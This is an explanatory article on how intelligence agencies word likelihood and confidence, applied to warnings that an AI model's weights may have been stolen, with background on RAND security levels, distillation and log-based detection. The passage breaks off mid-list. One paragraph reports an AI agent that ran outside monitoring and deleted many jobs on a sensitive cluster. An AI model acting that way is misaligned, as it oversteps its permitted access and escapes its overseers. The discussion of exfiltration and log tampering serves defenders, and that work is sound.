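# Estimative language and confidence levels in warnings of possible AI weight theft

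## What a warning of possible weight theft claims

A warning of possible weight theft is a message to an AI developer that somebody may have copied one of its models to a place outside the developer's control. The sender may be a government agency or a private security firm, and it rarely has proof. Its analysts therefore write in estimative language, the standard wording for judgments that are not established facts, such as "likely" or "we assess". They may add a confidence level, which rates how sound the basis of the judgment is as high, moderate or low. Executives have to decide from a sentence or two of this kind whether to take systems offline, call in investigators or wait, so they first need to know exactly what the sender claims happened.

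### Weights, distillation and the trouble with proof

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, which the developer sets by adjusting them repeatedly while the model processes enormous amounts of data. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the end product of all the costly computing, data and research that go into such a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, someone who already has the weights needs only its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters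 of a word).

A state that steals weights therefore skips most of the cost of development. It can also use the model without the safety limits the developer imposes on the public version, as Newsit pointed out in the Greek news report *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that if China reached advanced artificial general intelligence before the United States, through its own work or espionage, it could gain military and economic superiority. By December 2026, states had a more concrete reason to want the weights, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) had just described unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread.

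Distillation differs from copying the weights. A rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's behaviour, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack weights because its subject covers mimicry as well as copying. An executive who reads the word "theft" in a warning therefore has reason to ask which of the two the sender means.

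Distillation and weight theft also leave different evidence. A distiller has to use the developer's own service, where the developer can count the exchanges. Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful when the attacker has roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves at tasks such as coding or cyber-offence, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's reading of that document. A thief with the weights runs the model on other machines, where the developer can't see the exchanges.

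Copying a model's weights leaves every file in place and the model running as before, so confirmation of a theft has to come from traces, such as a record of access, a large flow of outgoing data, or the model turning up on somebody else's computers. The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to transfer. Two terabytes, for example, would take about 44 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days if the intruder kept to a tenth of that speed to avoid notice.

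Traces depend on reliable records, however. RAND asks for access logs from the lowest of its five security levels, but for hardware protection of the monitoring logs only from the fourth. Below that, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to edit or erase the entries. Sometimes there is no record at all. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's report in which an AI agent, running outside the company's monitoring, deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic thinks that this was an accident and that the agent meant to remove only jobs it had started itself, but cannot confirm it. The company found out because the jobs were gone, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so nobody would notice it that way.

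### Who sends a warning and who reads it

Different senders see different evidence of a possible theft. An intelligence agency may intercept foreign communications, or find the weights on a foreign server, without learning how they got there. Police may come across a developer's name while investigating somebody else. A security firm knows the tools that intruders use and may recognise them on the developer's network. A cloud provider that hosts a developer's weights sees logins and traffic but often cannot tell who is behind them.

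Developers do receive outside information in this way. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For roughly two weeks, they could use the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken any weights. The contractors could query the model as a customer can, which is very different from having a copy of its weights.

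At the company that receives the warning, the security chief usually has to judge the technical content and start looking for signs of theft. The lawyers ask what the warning obliges the company to disclose and to whom. The chief executive weighs measures that would interrupt the business, and the board may want to know why it is hearing about the matter now. Most of these readers have never worked with the kind of evidence behind such a warning, and some will see only its wording.

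### How exposed the developers are

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

RAND defined each level by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

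| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and wholly untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year |
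| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

These definitions are themselves estimative. RAND defines a system at levels 1 to 4 as one that "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, and a system at level 5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable.

Level 3 would thus hold off criminals but leave a developer open to a determined foreign intelligence service. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). This rating deserves some caution because the public evidence for it comes from two unnamed people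 and one named expert. RAND also never intended its levels as a compliance standard, and it called deciding which real systems meet them "challenging and even controversial". The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

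Anthropic's own account is consistent with the newspaper's. According to ai.rud.is, the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its weight protections address cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher standard that would cover them. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them.

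Anthropic calls this set of protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It differs from RAND's level 3, which covers insiders. According to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

All of this measures vulnerability and is not evidence of theft. newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of the December report, says explicitly that the assessment concerns how well the systems would resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has taken the models. A low security level makes a theft more plausible once other evidence points to one, and an analyst may fairly count it as background, but it cannot replace that other evidence.

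### What governments and developers have said in public

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly said that a state stole a frontier model's weights, or that it suspected a state of doing so. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither case involved an accusation against a foreign government.

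Other public statements describe related threats without claiming that weights have been stolen. Arnold wrote that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely targeting" American AI laboratories, which is a judgment about attempts. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated the two companies, as reported in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. His estimate was of infiltration, and he spoke of theft as something that insiders could carry out at any time.

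The absence of known weight thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND noted that most well-resourced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The claims inside one warning

Suppose that the developer of an imaginary frontier model, Model X, receives this invented warning:

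> We assess that a state-linked actor likely copied the weights of Model X. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.

On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Here it is the probability that somebody working with a state got into the developer's systems, reached the weights and took out a complete copy. The developer will also want to know whether the intruder is still there, which the warning does not cover.

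Some of these claims can be true when others are false. An intruder may spend months on office laptops without finding where the weights are stored, or may reach the store and hit a bandwidth limit. A partial copy will not ordinarily run. Whether a copy of the weights is complete does at least have a definite answer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which are a single digital artefact, with research know-how, which is scattered across documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation.

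Invented figures show how much the difference matters. Say that analysts put the chance of an intrusion at 70 per cent. If there was one, they give an even chance that the intruder reached the weights. If the intruder did reach them, they think it 40 per cent probable that a full copy left. The probability of theft by this route is then

0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.14, or 14 per cent.

The last two assumptions are that there is an 80 per cent chance that a particular state was behind the theft if a full copy left, and an even chance that the intruder is still inside if there was an intrusion.

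| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion happened | Unfamiliar logins, malicious software on company machines | 70% |
| The intruder reached the weights | Access records from the weight store | 35% |
| A full copy left | Outgoing traffic of matching size, the model running elsewhere | 14% |
| A full copy left and a named state took it | Tools or servers known from that state's earlier operations, intercepted messages | 11% |
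| The intruder is still inside | Live connections, stolen credentials still in use | 35% |

An analyst with these figures could correctly write that an intrusion was likely, even though there was an 86 per cent chance that no full copy of the weights had gone out through it. An executive who reads "likely intrusion" under the heading "possible weight theft" can easily apply the 70 per cent to the theft and overestimate its probability fivefold. Multiplying the figures does not require the steps to be independent, because each figure after the first already assumes that the earlier steps took place. The result covers only theft through this intrusion. An employee with legitimate access could copy the weights without any intrusion, and a complete estimate would have to add that probability.

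The warning about Model X makes a much stronger claim. If its four parts (intrusion, access, full copy, link to a state) were equally probable, each given the ones before it, each would need a probability of just over 86 per cent for the whole claim to reach 55 per cent. An analyst who starts from a suspicious login will seldom be able to justify that figure. But an agency may instead start by finding the weights of Model X on a foreign ministry's server. It can then be nearly certain of the copy and its holder while knowing nothing about how the weights got there, and the developer's own logs may show no intrusion.

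Published estimates need the same care, because they may cover only one step in a theft. In the press release for its report, RAND (2024) gave the most capable states a better than 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, and an amateur less than 20 per cent. RAND assumed a target with only the most basic defences, and it counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if no weights were taken.

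## How intelligence agencies put likelihood into words

In 2015, US intelligence agencies adopted a scale that defines "likely" as a 55 to 80 per cent chance, after more than sixty years of argument over whether such words should have fixed meanings. Knowing this history helps a developer understand which words in a warning stand for numerical ranges and which senders have to use them that way.

### "A serious possibility"

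In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw the drafting, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled the conversation in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

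Kent answered that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. The board had agreed on a phrase without noticing that its members disagreed about the judgment, and Kent wondered whether the same had happened in the 28 earlier estimates.

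Surviving drafts of the CIA's *NIE-29* contain other wordings. In one, an attack "must be considered" a serious possibility, and in another the possibility "cannot be overlooked". The State Department could not have worked out the odds from either.

Kent distinguished facts, judgments about things that somebody could find out, and judgments about things that nobody yet knows. An airfield on a reconnaissance photograph is a fact. The statement that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield is a judgment, which he put at about 90 per cent because the evidence was strong but circumstantial. A statement about whether its owners will lengthen the runway is a forecast, and the owners may not have decided yet. By this division, a warning that somebody has copied a model's weights is a judgment that better evidence could settle, because the copying has either happened or not, while a statement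 about what a foreign state will do with the weights is a forecast.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to attach numbers to words. They began with 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but dropped this version because its distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They ended up with five bands:

- almost certain: 93 per cent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 per cent, give or take about 12
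- chances about even: 50 per cent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 per cent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 per cent, give or take about 5

Kent treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable", and "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not". He reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he said writers must never modify the word. "Serious possibility" broke that rule because "serious" suggests odds without stating them.

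Many colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it. Kent called those who argued against it "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets believed that writing about human affairs can convey only a general sense. They liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest the odds when the evidence would not support "probably". Kent considered this fudging. He conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. "I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote. After Foster left, Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and pestered his colleagues instead.

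Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published in the CIA's journal, found that readers agreed on the meaning of some words far more than others. Wark sent intelligence analysts a questionnaire listing 41 expressions and sent policy staffs a simplified version. The 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who replied could give each expression on their list a percentage or mark it "Not Applicable". He counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70 per cent of respondents chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer. "Likely" met this standard, with 83 per cent of the analysts within 10 points of its most common value, 70 per cent. "Serious possibility" failed with 49 per cent, and the analysts' answers clustered around two different figures. Wark admitted that he had run the survey informally and that people who disliked numerical definitions had probably not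 bothered to reply.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, had already printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates when it decided to try percentages. Marchio (2014) reconstructed the trial in *If the Weatherman Can* from declassified papers and an interview with Samuel Wilson, the general who took over the agency in May 1976. Much of the pressure came from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who had repeatedly complained about vague phrases such as "it is believed". Wilson and his predecessor, Daniel Graham, agreed, and Wilson said that if the weatherman could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

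From January 1976, DIA analysts put two ratings into the text of selected reports. A percentage gave the probability that a judgment was valid, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers of its intelligence notices how useful the ratings were, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the agency's judgment and made briefings more credible. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976 the agency therefore extended the percentages to all major judgments in the notices and dropped the letters.

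The survey is weak evidence for using percentages. Only 17 per cent of the readers replied, and people with strong views are more likely to do so. The agency also asked whether the numbers were useful, but did not test whether readers understood them or whether the judgments turned out to be right.

The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document explaining why it ended, but he pointed to several causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence for a 1977 study and reported that none had mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. Eugene Tighe, the next director, had earlier doubted that anyone could usefully express uncertainty this way. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. The agencies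 were also busy with congressional investigations, budget cuts and a run of foreign crises.

Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time, told Marchio that the percentages had not always worked well, partly because training was poor and partly because the agency did not consistently track the accuracy of its judgments. Inconsistent tracking probably weakened the case for numbers more than the complaints about precision did. Without consistent records, nobody could tell whether judgments rated at 70 per cent came true about 70 per cent of the time.

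### How the scale became a rule

For the next quarter of a century, most estimates expressed likelihood only in words. But a 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme used a five-step scale, from "very low" for less than 10 per cent to "very high" for more than 90, and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction renewed attention to how analysts express uncertainty. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a reform act that Congress passed in 2004 required ODNI, then a new coordinating office, to make someone responsible for the standards of intelligence reports. In March 2005 the commission that investigated the Iraq failure found that analysts had not adequately stated the basis or assumptions of their most critical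 judgments, and it called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. Soon afterwards the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, began to include a text box that explained its wording. The box ranked terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" but gave no percentages.

The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the directive on analytic standards, followed on 21 June 2007, under the Director of National Intelligence Mike McConnell, as FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* reported. FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes government documents on security. Officials drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but according to Marchio nobody ever approved them as policy. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, recommended in 2011 that analysts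 attach numerical probabilities to their judgments whenever possible. James Clapper, by then the director, signed a revised directive on 2 January 2015, and it contains the scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets it out in seven bands with two rows of terms:

| Probability | First row of terms | Second row of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
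| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must express likelihood with a term from one of these rows. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix rows, and those who do must add a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same probability. Without the disclaimer, an executive who reads that an intrusion was "likely" on page one and "probable" on page three might think the analyst had changed the estimate.

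The bands are narrow at the ends and wider in between, with "unlikely" and "likely" each covering 25 percentage points. Adjacent bands share a boundary, so an analyst who estimates exactly 80 per cent may write either "likely" or "very likely". In December 2014 Marchio described a draft that would have allowed analysts to use numbers instead of words. The signed version lists the percentages under the terms, and it remains unclear whether an analyst may use them alone.

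The likelihood scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* has the same bands in the amended version as in the text that Clapper signed. The amendments deal with annual training and the position of the ombuds, the official to whom analysts can take concerns about bias or political pressure.

No replacement for ICD 203 had appeared by late July 2026. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it, with a notice that all the community's policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". FAS's independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, gave no date later than January 2015 for it. The review could still change the scale, and ODNI has fewer people to do the work. It had about 2,000 employees in early 2025 and little more than half as many by July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about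 200 jobs since June 1*.

Officials still appeal to analytic standards. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised after a review found that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence (Lyngaas 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). That dispute was about bias, so it does not show how carefully analysts choose between "likely" and "very likely".

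In The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst doubts that analysts think much about the percentages. The analyst recalled writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only "a tiny percentage" had used the ICD 203 framework, and said colleagues simply wrote "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's impression, but it gives a developer a reason to ask whether the sender of a warning had the scale in mind. The analyst proposed four bands instead of seven, arguing in part that the present scale demands precision to within five percentage points. That is wrong for "likely", whose band spans 25 points. A contributor to a separate Cipher Brief opinion piece warned that analysts and managers might let the standards become a bureaucratic performance.

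### The British yardstick

British agencies use a different scale. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office, maintains a Probability Yardstick, which the National Cyber Security Centre has printed in its threat assessments. It also has seven bands, but its percentages are approximate and there are gaps between them:

| British term | British range | US terms for the same range |
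|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | almost no chance |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | very unlikely |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | unlikely |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | unlikely (up to 45%), roughly even chance (above 45%) |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | likely |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | very likely |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | almost certain |

The six gaps are each five points wide, so 30 of the 100 points have no term. An analyst who puts a theft at 78 per cent has to decide whether "likely" or "highly likely" better describes the evidence. The gaps prevent neighbouring terms from standing for the same probability, as "likely" and "very likely" can at 80 per cent on the American scale, but a reader can't tell when an analyst has rounded up or down. The British scale also has no term for an even chance, since "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 per cent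 and "likely" starts at 55.

On the British yardstick, "realistic possibility" means that an event is nearly as probable as not. It is the British term that an American reader is most likely to get wrong, because it looks like the "serious possibility" of 1951 and might be taken for a polite way of mentioning a remote risk. If a British agency sees a realistic possibility that somebody has copied a developer's weights, it puts the chance at four in ten or slightly more.

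Even terms that both countries use cover different ranges, and the ranges have moved since the 1960s:

| Term | Kent | Wark's analysts | ODNI | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% | 95–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% | 25–35% |

"Likely" means better than even in all four columns, and its range in each includes 63 to 75 per cent. A reader who doesn't know which system the sender follows can therefore conclude that the sender thinks the event more probable than not. "Unlikely" is harder to interpret because it can mean anything from one chance in ten to almost one in two.

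### Words that are not on the scale

Many phrases that might appear in a warning are not in ICD 203's table, most commonly "possible", "may", "might" and "could". *On the Accuracy*, a later article in the CIA's journal, summarized Kent's view as a rule that "is possible" and "may be" express no judgment of probability. "It is possible that a state-linked actor copied the weights of Model X" would then mean only that the sender cannot exclude it, which is true of almost every developer with valuable weights. As Kent knew, ordinary speakers often use "possible" to mean less likely than "probable", so a reader may infer a low probability that the author never intended.

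Wark's respondents had no agreed meaning for "possibly", "might" or "could". They narrowly agreed on "may", which 73 per cent of analysts placed near 50 per cent, but his method may have contributed to this result. When a respondent marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so someone who thought a word covered everything from 10 to 90 per cent was recorded as answering 50.

Kent noted that analysts also used "could" for capability, as in a statement that the Soviets could develop a certain radar although there was no evidence that they were doing so. A sentence such as "this group could copy the weights of Model X" may therefore describe the group's ability without implying that it has tried.

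The National Intelligence Council's text box distinguished between two phrases that most readers would treat as equivalent. Analysts used "might" when they could not assess the likelihood of an event, usually because information was missing or fragmentary. They used "we cannot rule out" for an event they considered unlikely or remote but whose consequences they thought serious enough to mention. If an agency that follows this usage tells an executive "we cannot rule out that the weights have left your network," its analysts think this is unlikely. If they write "the weights might have left your network," they are giving no estimate, and the probability could be high.

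A sender may also write "we have information indicating that somebody copied the weights". This describes the sender's information without stating how reliable it is or whether the sender believes it. Kent complained that writers who used "suggests" and "indicates" almost never weighed the evidence behind them, and only 51 per cent of Wark's analysts gave a figure near the most common one for "indicates that". ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish information from the judgments they base on it, so a reader can reasonably ask for the missing judgment.

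### Where the directive does not reach

ICD 203 applies to the US intelligence community as federal law defines it, and to any other government unit that the president designates, or that the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the unit's department jointly designate. It does not apply to "purely law enforcement information". If a document mixes law enforcement information with intelligence, the standards cover only the intelligence.

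The same word in a warning to a developer may therefore follow different rules, depending on who wrote it. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community, but CISA, which joined it in the September 2026 accusation over distillation, does not. The FBI does both intelligence and criminal work, so its notice to a company may come from an analyst who has to use the scale or from an investigator who does not. If detectives found the name of Model X on a seized laptop and wrote that its weights were "likely" copied, they might mean a 60 per cent chance, a 90 per cent chance, or only that they think it happened.

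Private security firms, and cloud providers that report strange traffic, have no obligation to follow the directive. They can adopt the American scale, publish their own or use "likely" as people do in conversation, and the developer can only find out which by looking for a definition or asking. Even inside the intelligence community, ODNI lets analysts apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose, sources and deadline, so an urgent notice may be much less detailed than a full assessment.

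Different professions have long used the same words differently. Kent found that aerial photograph interpreters wrote "possible" where he would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Members of one research project had labelled military units as "firm", and admitted when he questioned them that this meant about 90 to 95 per cent. All of these people worked for the same government. A modern intelligence agency and a commercial security firm have much less in common, so their use of these words may differ even more.

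### What "likely" commits its author to

The invented warning about Model X would follow ICD 203 if an intelligence agency had sent it. Its likelihood term comes from the directive's scale, and it puts "likely" and "moderate confidence" in separate sentences, because analysts may not combine a likelihood term and a confidence level in one sentence.

It also begins with "we assess", which might seem to weaken the claim. Kent saw the same problem with "we believe", which he listed as a synonym of "probable". A reader who took "we believe it likely" literally would multiply 75 per cent by 75 per cent and get 56. He said readers should take the odds from "likely" and ignore the verb. The National Intelligence Council similarly treated "we assess" as a sign that what follows is a judgment and not a proven fact.

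An analyst who writes that a state-linked actor "likely" copied the weights is therefore putting the probability between 55 and 80 per cent. At 50 per cent the analyst would have had to write "roughly even chance", and at 85 per cent "very likely". That leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the claim is false, perhaps because nobody took the weights or because the thief had no link to a state. The odds in favour run from 11 to 9 at the bottom of the band to 4 to 1 at the top, and readers can't tell from the word alone where in that range the analyst's estimate falls.

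One false alarm does not prove that an agency was wrong to call a theft "likely," meaning a 55 to 80 percent chance. If the agency sent warnings with the same wording to 20 developers and its estimates were accurate, about 11 to 16 of the warnings would be correct and the other 4 to 9 would be mistaken. Only a record of many judgments could show whether the events it calls "likely" happen that often, and the recipient of a single warning does not have one.

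"Unlikely" deserves the same care. If the agency put the probability at 30 per cent, its analysts would have to write that a state-linked actor was "unlikely" to have copied the weights, or leave the judgment out. Kent warned in a footnote that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that "unlikely" will probably sound more negative than the author intends. An executive who stops reading at the word would be disregarding an almost one-in-three chance that a state-linked actor has a copy of Model X.

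## What confidence levels mean and how readers mistake them

The invented warning about Model X ends with "We have moderate confidence in this judgment." "Moderate" describes the strength of the judgment's basis, which includes the sources, the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion, and the assumptions that fill the gaps. It doesn't change the probability, which the word "likely" has already given.

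Two analysts can agree, for different reasons, that a theft is 70 per cent likely. One has access records from the weight store and a burst of outgoing traffic about the size of the weights, and has had time to rule out innocent explanations. The other has a single remark from an informant and a general belief that foreign services want such models. The first analyst's estimate deserves a higher confidence level, even though the likelihood is the same.

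Soundness can also stay the same while the likelihood changes. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser illustrated this in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018) with a card drawn from a shuffled deck, which has a one-in-two chance of being black, a one-in-four chance of being a diamond and a one-in-thirteen chance of being an ace. Anyone who knows what is in the deck has equally good grounds for all three figures.

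### What high, moderate and low stand for

The National Intelligence Council explains its confidence levels in the same text box as its likelihood terms. This is the substance of its wording of January 2017, with invented examples in the last column:

| Level | Meaning | What it might rest on in a warning of weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good information from several sources | Intercepted messages about the copying, and traffic records that match them |
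| Moderate | Credible and plausible information, but too weak or too little corroborated for a higher level | One trusted informant who describes the copying, with no independent support |
| Low | Doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or questionable sources | A stranger on a criminal forum who offers the weights for sale without showing any |

The council added that a high-confidence judgment is not a fact and may turn out to be wrong.

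Friedman and Zeckhauser objected to the emphasis on the number of sources in both the council's and the Defense Intelligence Agency's guidelines. They argued that one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible witness can justify a criminal conviction. For example, a file on a seized server that exactly matched the developer's weights would by itself prove that a copy had left, while twenty forum posts might all trace back to the same boastful seller.

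British analysts also rate confidence as high, moderate or low. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the rating reflects the "soundness and stability of the foundations" under an estimate of likelihood. Analysts arrive at it with an evaluation tool that has three categories:

- information base, meaning the information and sources behind the assessment
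- analytical rigour, meaning how the analysts examined that information
- complexity and volatility, meaning how the subject itself affects the assessment, for example because the situation is changing quickly

A British warning about an intruder who is still active could get a lower rating than one about a finished operation, even with equally good sources. Analysts add a written statement of what causes the remaining uncertainty, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident. This statement may be more useful to a developer than the rating, because it might name the logs the sender would like to see. The published guidance doesn't explain how the three categories combine or what separates a high rating from a moderate one.

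### A directive that names confidence and leaves it undefined

American analysts have a rule about where to put a confidence level in their text, but no common definition of the levels. ODNI's ICD 203 requires them to explain two kinds of uncertainty: how likely an event is, and how confident they are "in the basis for this judgment". It then refers to confidence "in an assessment or judgment", which may depend on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. This small change in wording is unfortunate because confidence in the basis can only be a rating of the evidence, whereas confidence in a judgment sounds like an estimate of how likely the judgment is to be true.

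Analysts don't have to use the confidence labels "high", "moderate" and "low", but if they do, they need to put the label and the likelihood term in separate sentences. "We assess with moderate confidence that a state-linked actor likely copied the weights" would break this rule. A reader of that sentence can't easily tell whether "moderate" describes the evidence or weakens "likely".

The rule came from senior officials' complaints about confusing confidence statements. In June 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to keep the two ideas in separate statements. His instruction covered the National Intelligence Council's products and the President's Daily Brief. He promised that it would become the standard for everyone, which it did in January 2015.

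An analyst can obey the ban on combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence and still leave out the likelihood. "We assess with high confidence that a state-linked actor copied the weights" complies, but the reader never learns how likely the theft is. Kristan Wheaton, a professor of intelligence studies, found many sentences like this in the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. One stated with "high confidence" that Iran would not be technically able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Wheaton complained in *Looking at the Fine Print* that "will not" implies certainty about a future event, and that a rating of the evidence makes sense only beside an estimate of likelihood.

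Wheaton also recalled a student's thesis that compared forty years of national estimates with what later happened. Statements with likelihood words were right about 75 per cent of the time, and statements phrased as certainties about 50 per cent. He cited the figures from memory, and analysts may have phrased their judgements as certainties more often on harder questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

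### What the intelligence agencies' own college found

In June 2024, ODNI released a paper on whether confidence levels were worth keeping (ODNI, 2024). It came from the National Intelligence University, which trains staff for the intelligence agencies. The paper's information ended in April 2019, five years before its release.

Much of the confusion has been traced to the term's history. In 1953 officials used "confidence" for the margin of error around figures for Soviet industrial production, which is close to its meaning in statistics. In 1984 a committee on weapons and space systems drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood phrases with ranges of probability and did not address the quality of evidence. Between 2000 and 2002 analysts attached explicit confidence levels to their main judgments without defining them. The most damaging case was the October 2002 estimate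 on Iraq, which stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser noted that this could have meant that the analysts put the probability at about 90 per cent, or that most of them agreed on a probability nearer 60.

The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to give a confidence level and explain it, again without a definition. The agencies then wrote their own definitions. Most adopted the National Intelligence Council's three levels, and all gave the greatest weight to the quality of the sources. But some also considered how many and what kind of assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, and whether somebody might be deceiving them. A judgment that rests on one well-placed informant could therefore get "moderate" from one agency and "low" from another that worries more about deception. Two agencies that warn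 a developer about the same incident with different confidence levels may still agree about what happened.

The paper also mentions "what appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products". It gives no count, so this is an impression, although it comes from people inside the system. If it is right, readers learn very little from "moderate", because they would see it on warnings with both strong and weak evidence. Disagreements continued after the 2015 rule about separate sentences, and several agencies were still issuing new instructions on confidence levels in 2018.

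The researchers set out four options:

- Reinforce the levels by giving all agencies one set of criteria, and test the new guidance before adopting it, with a real possibility that it fails.
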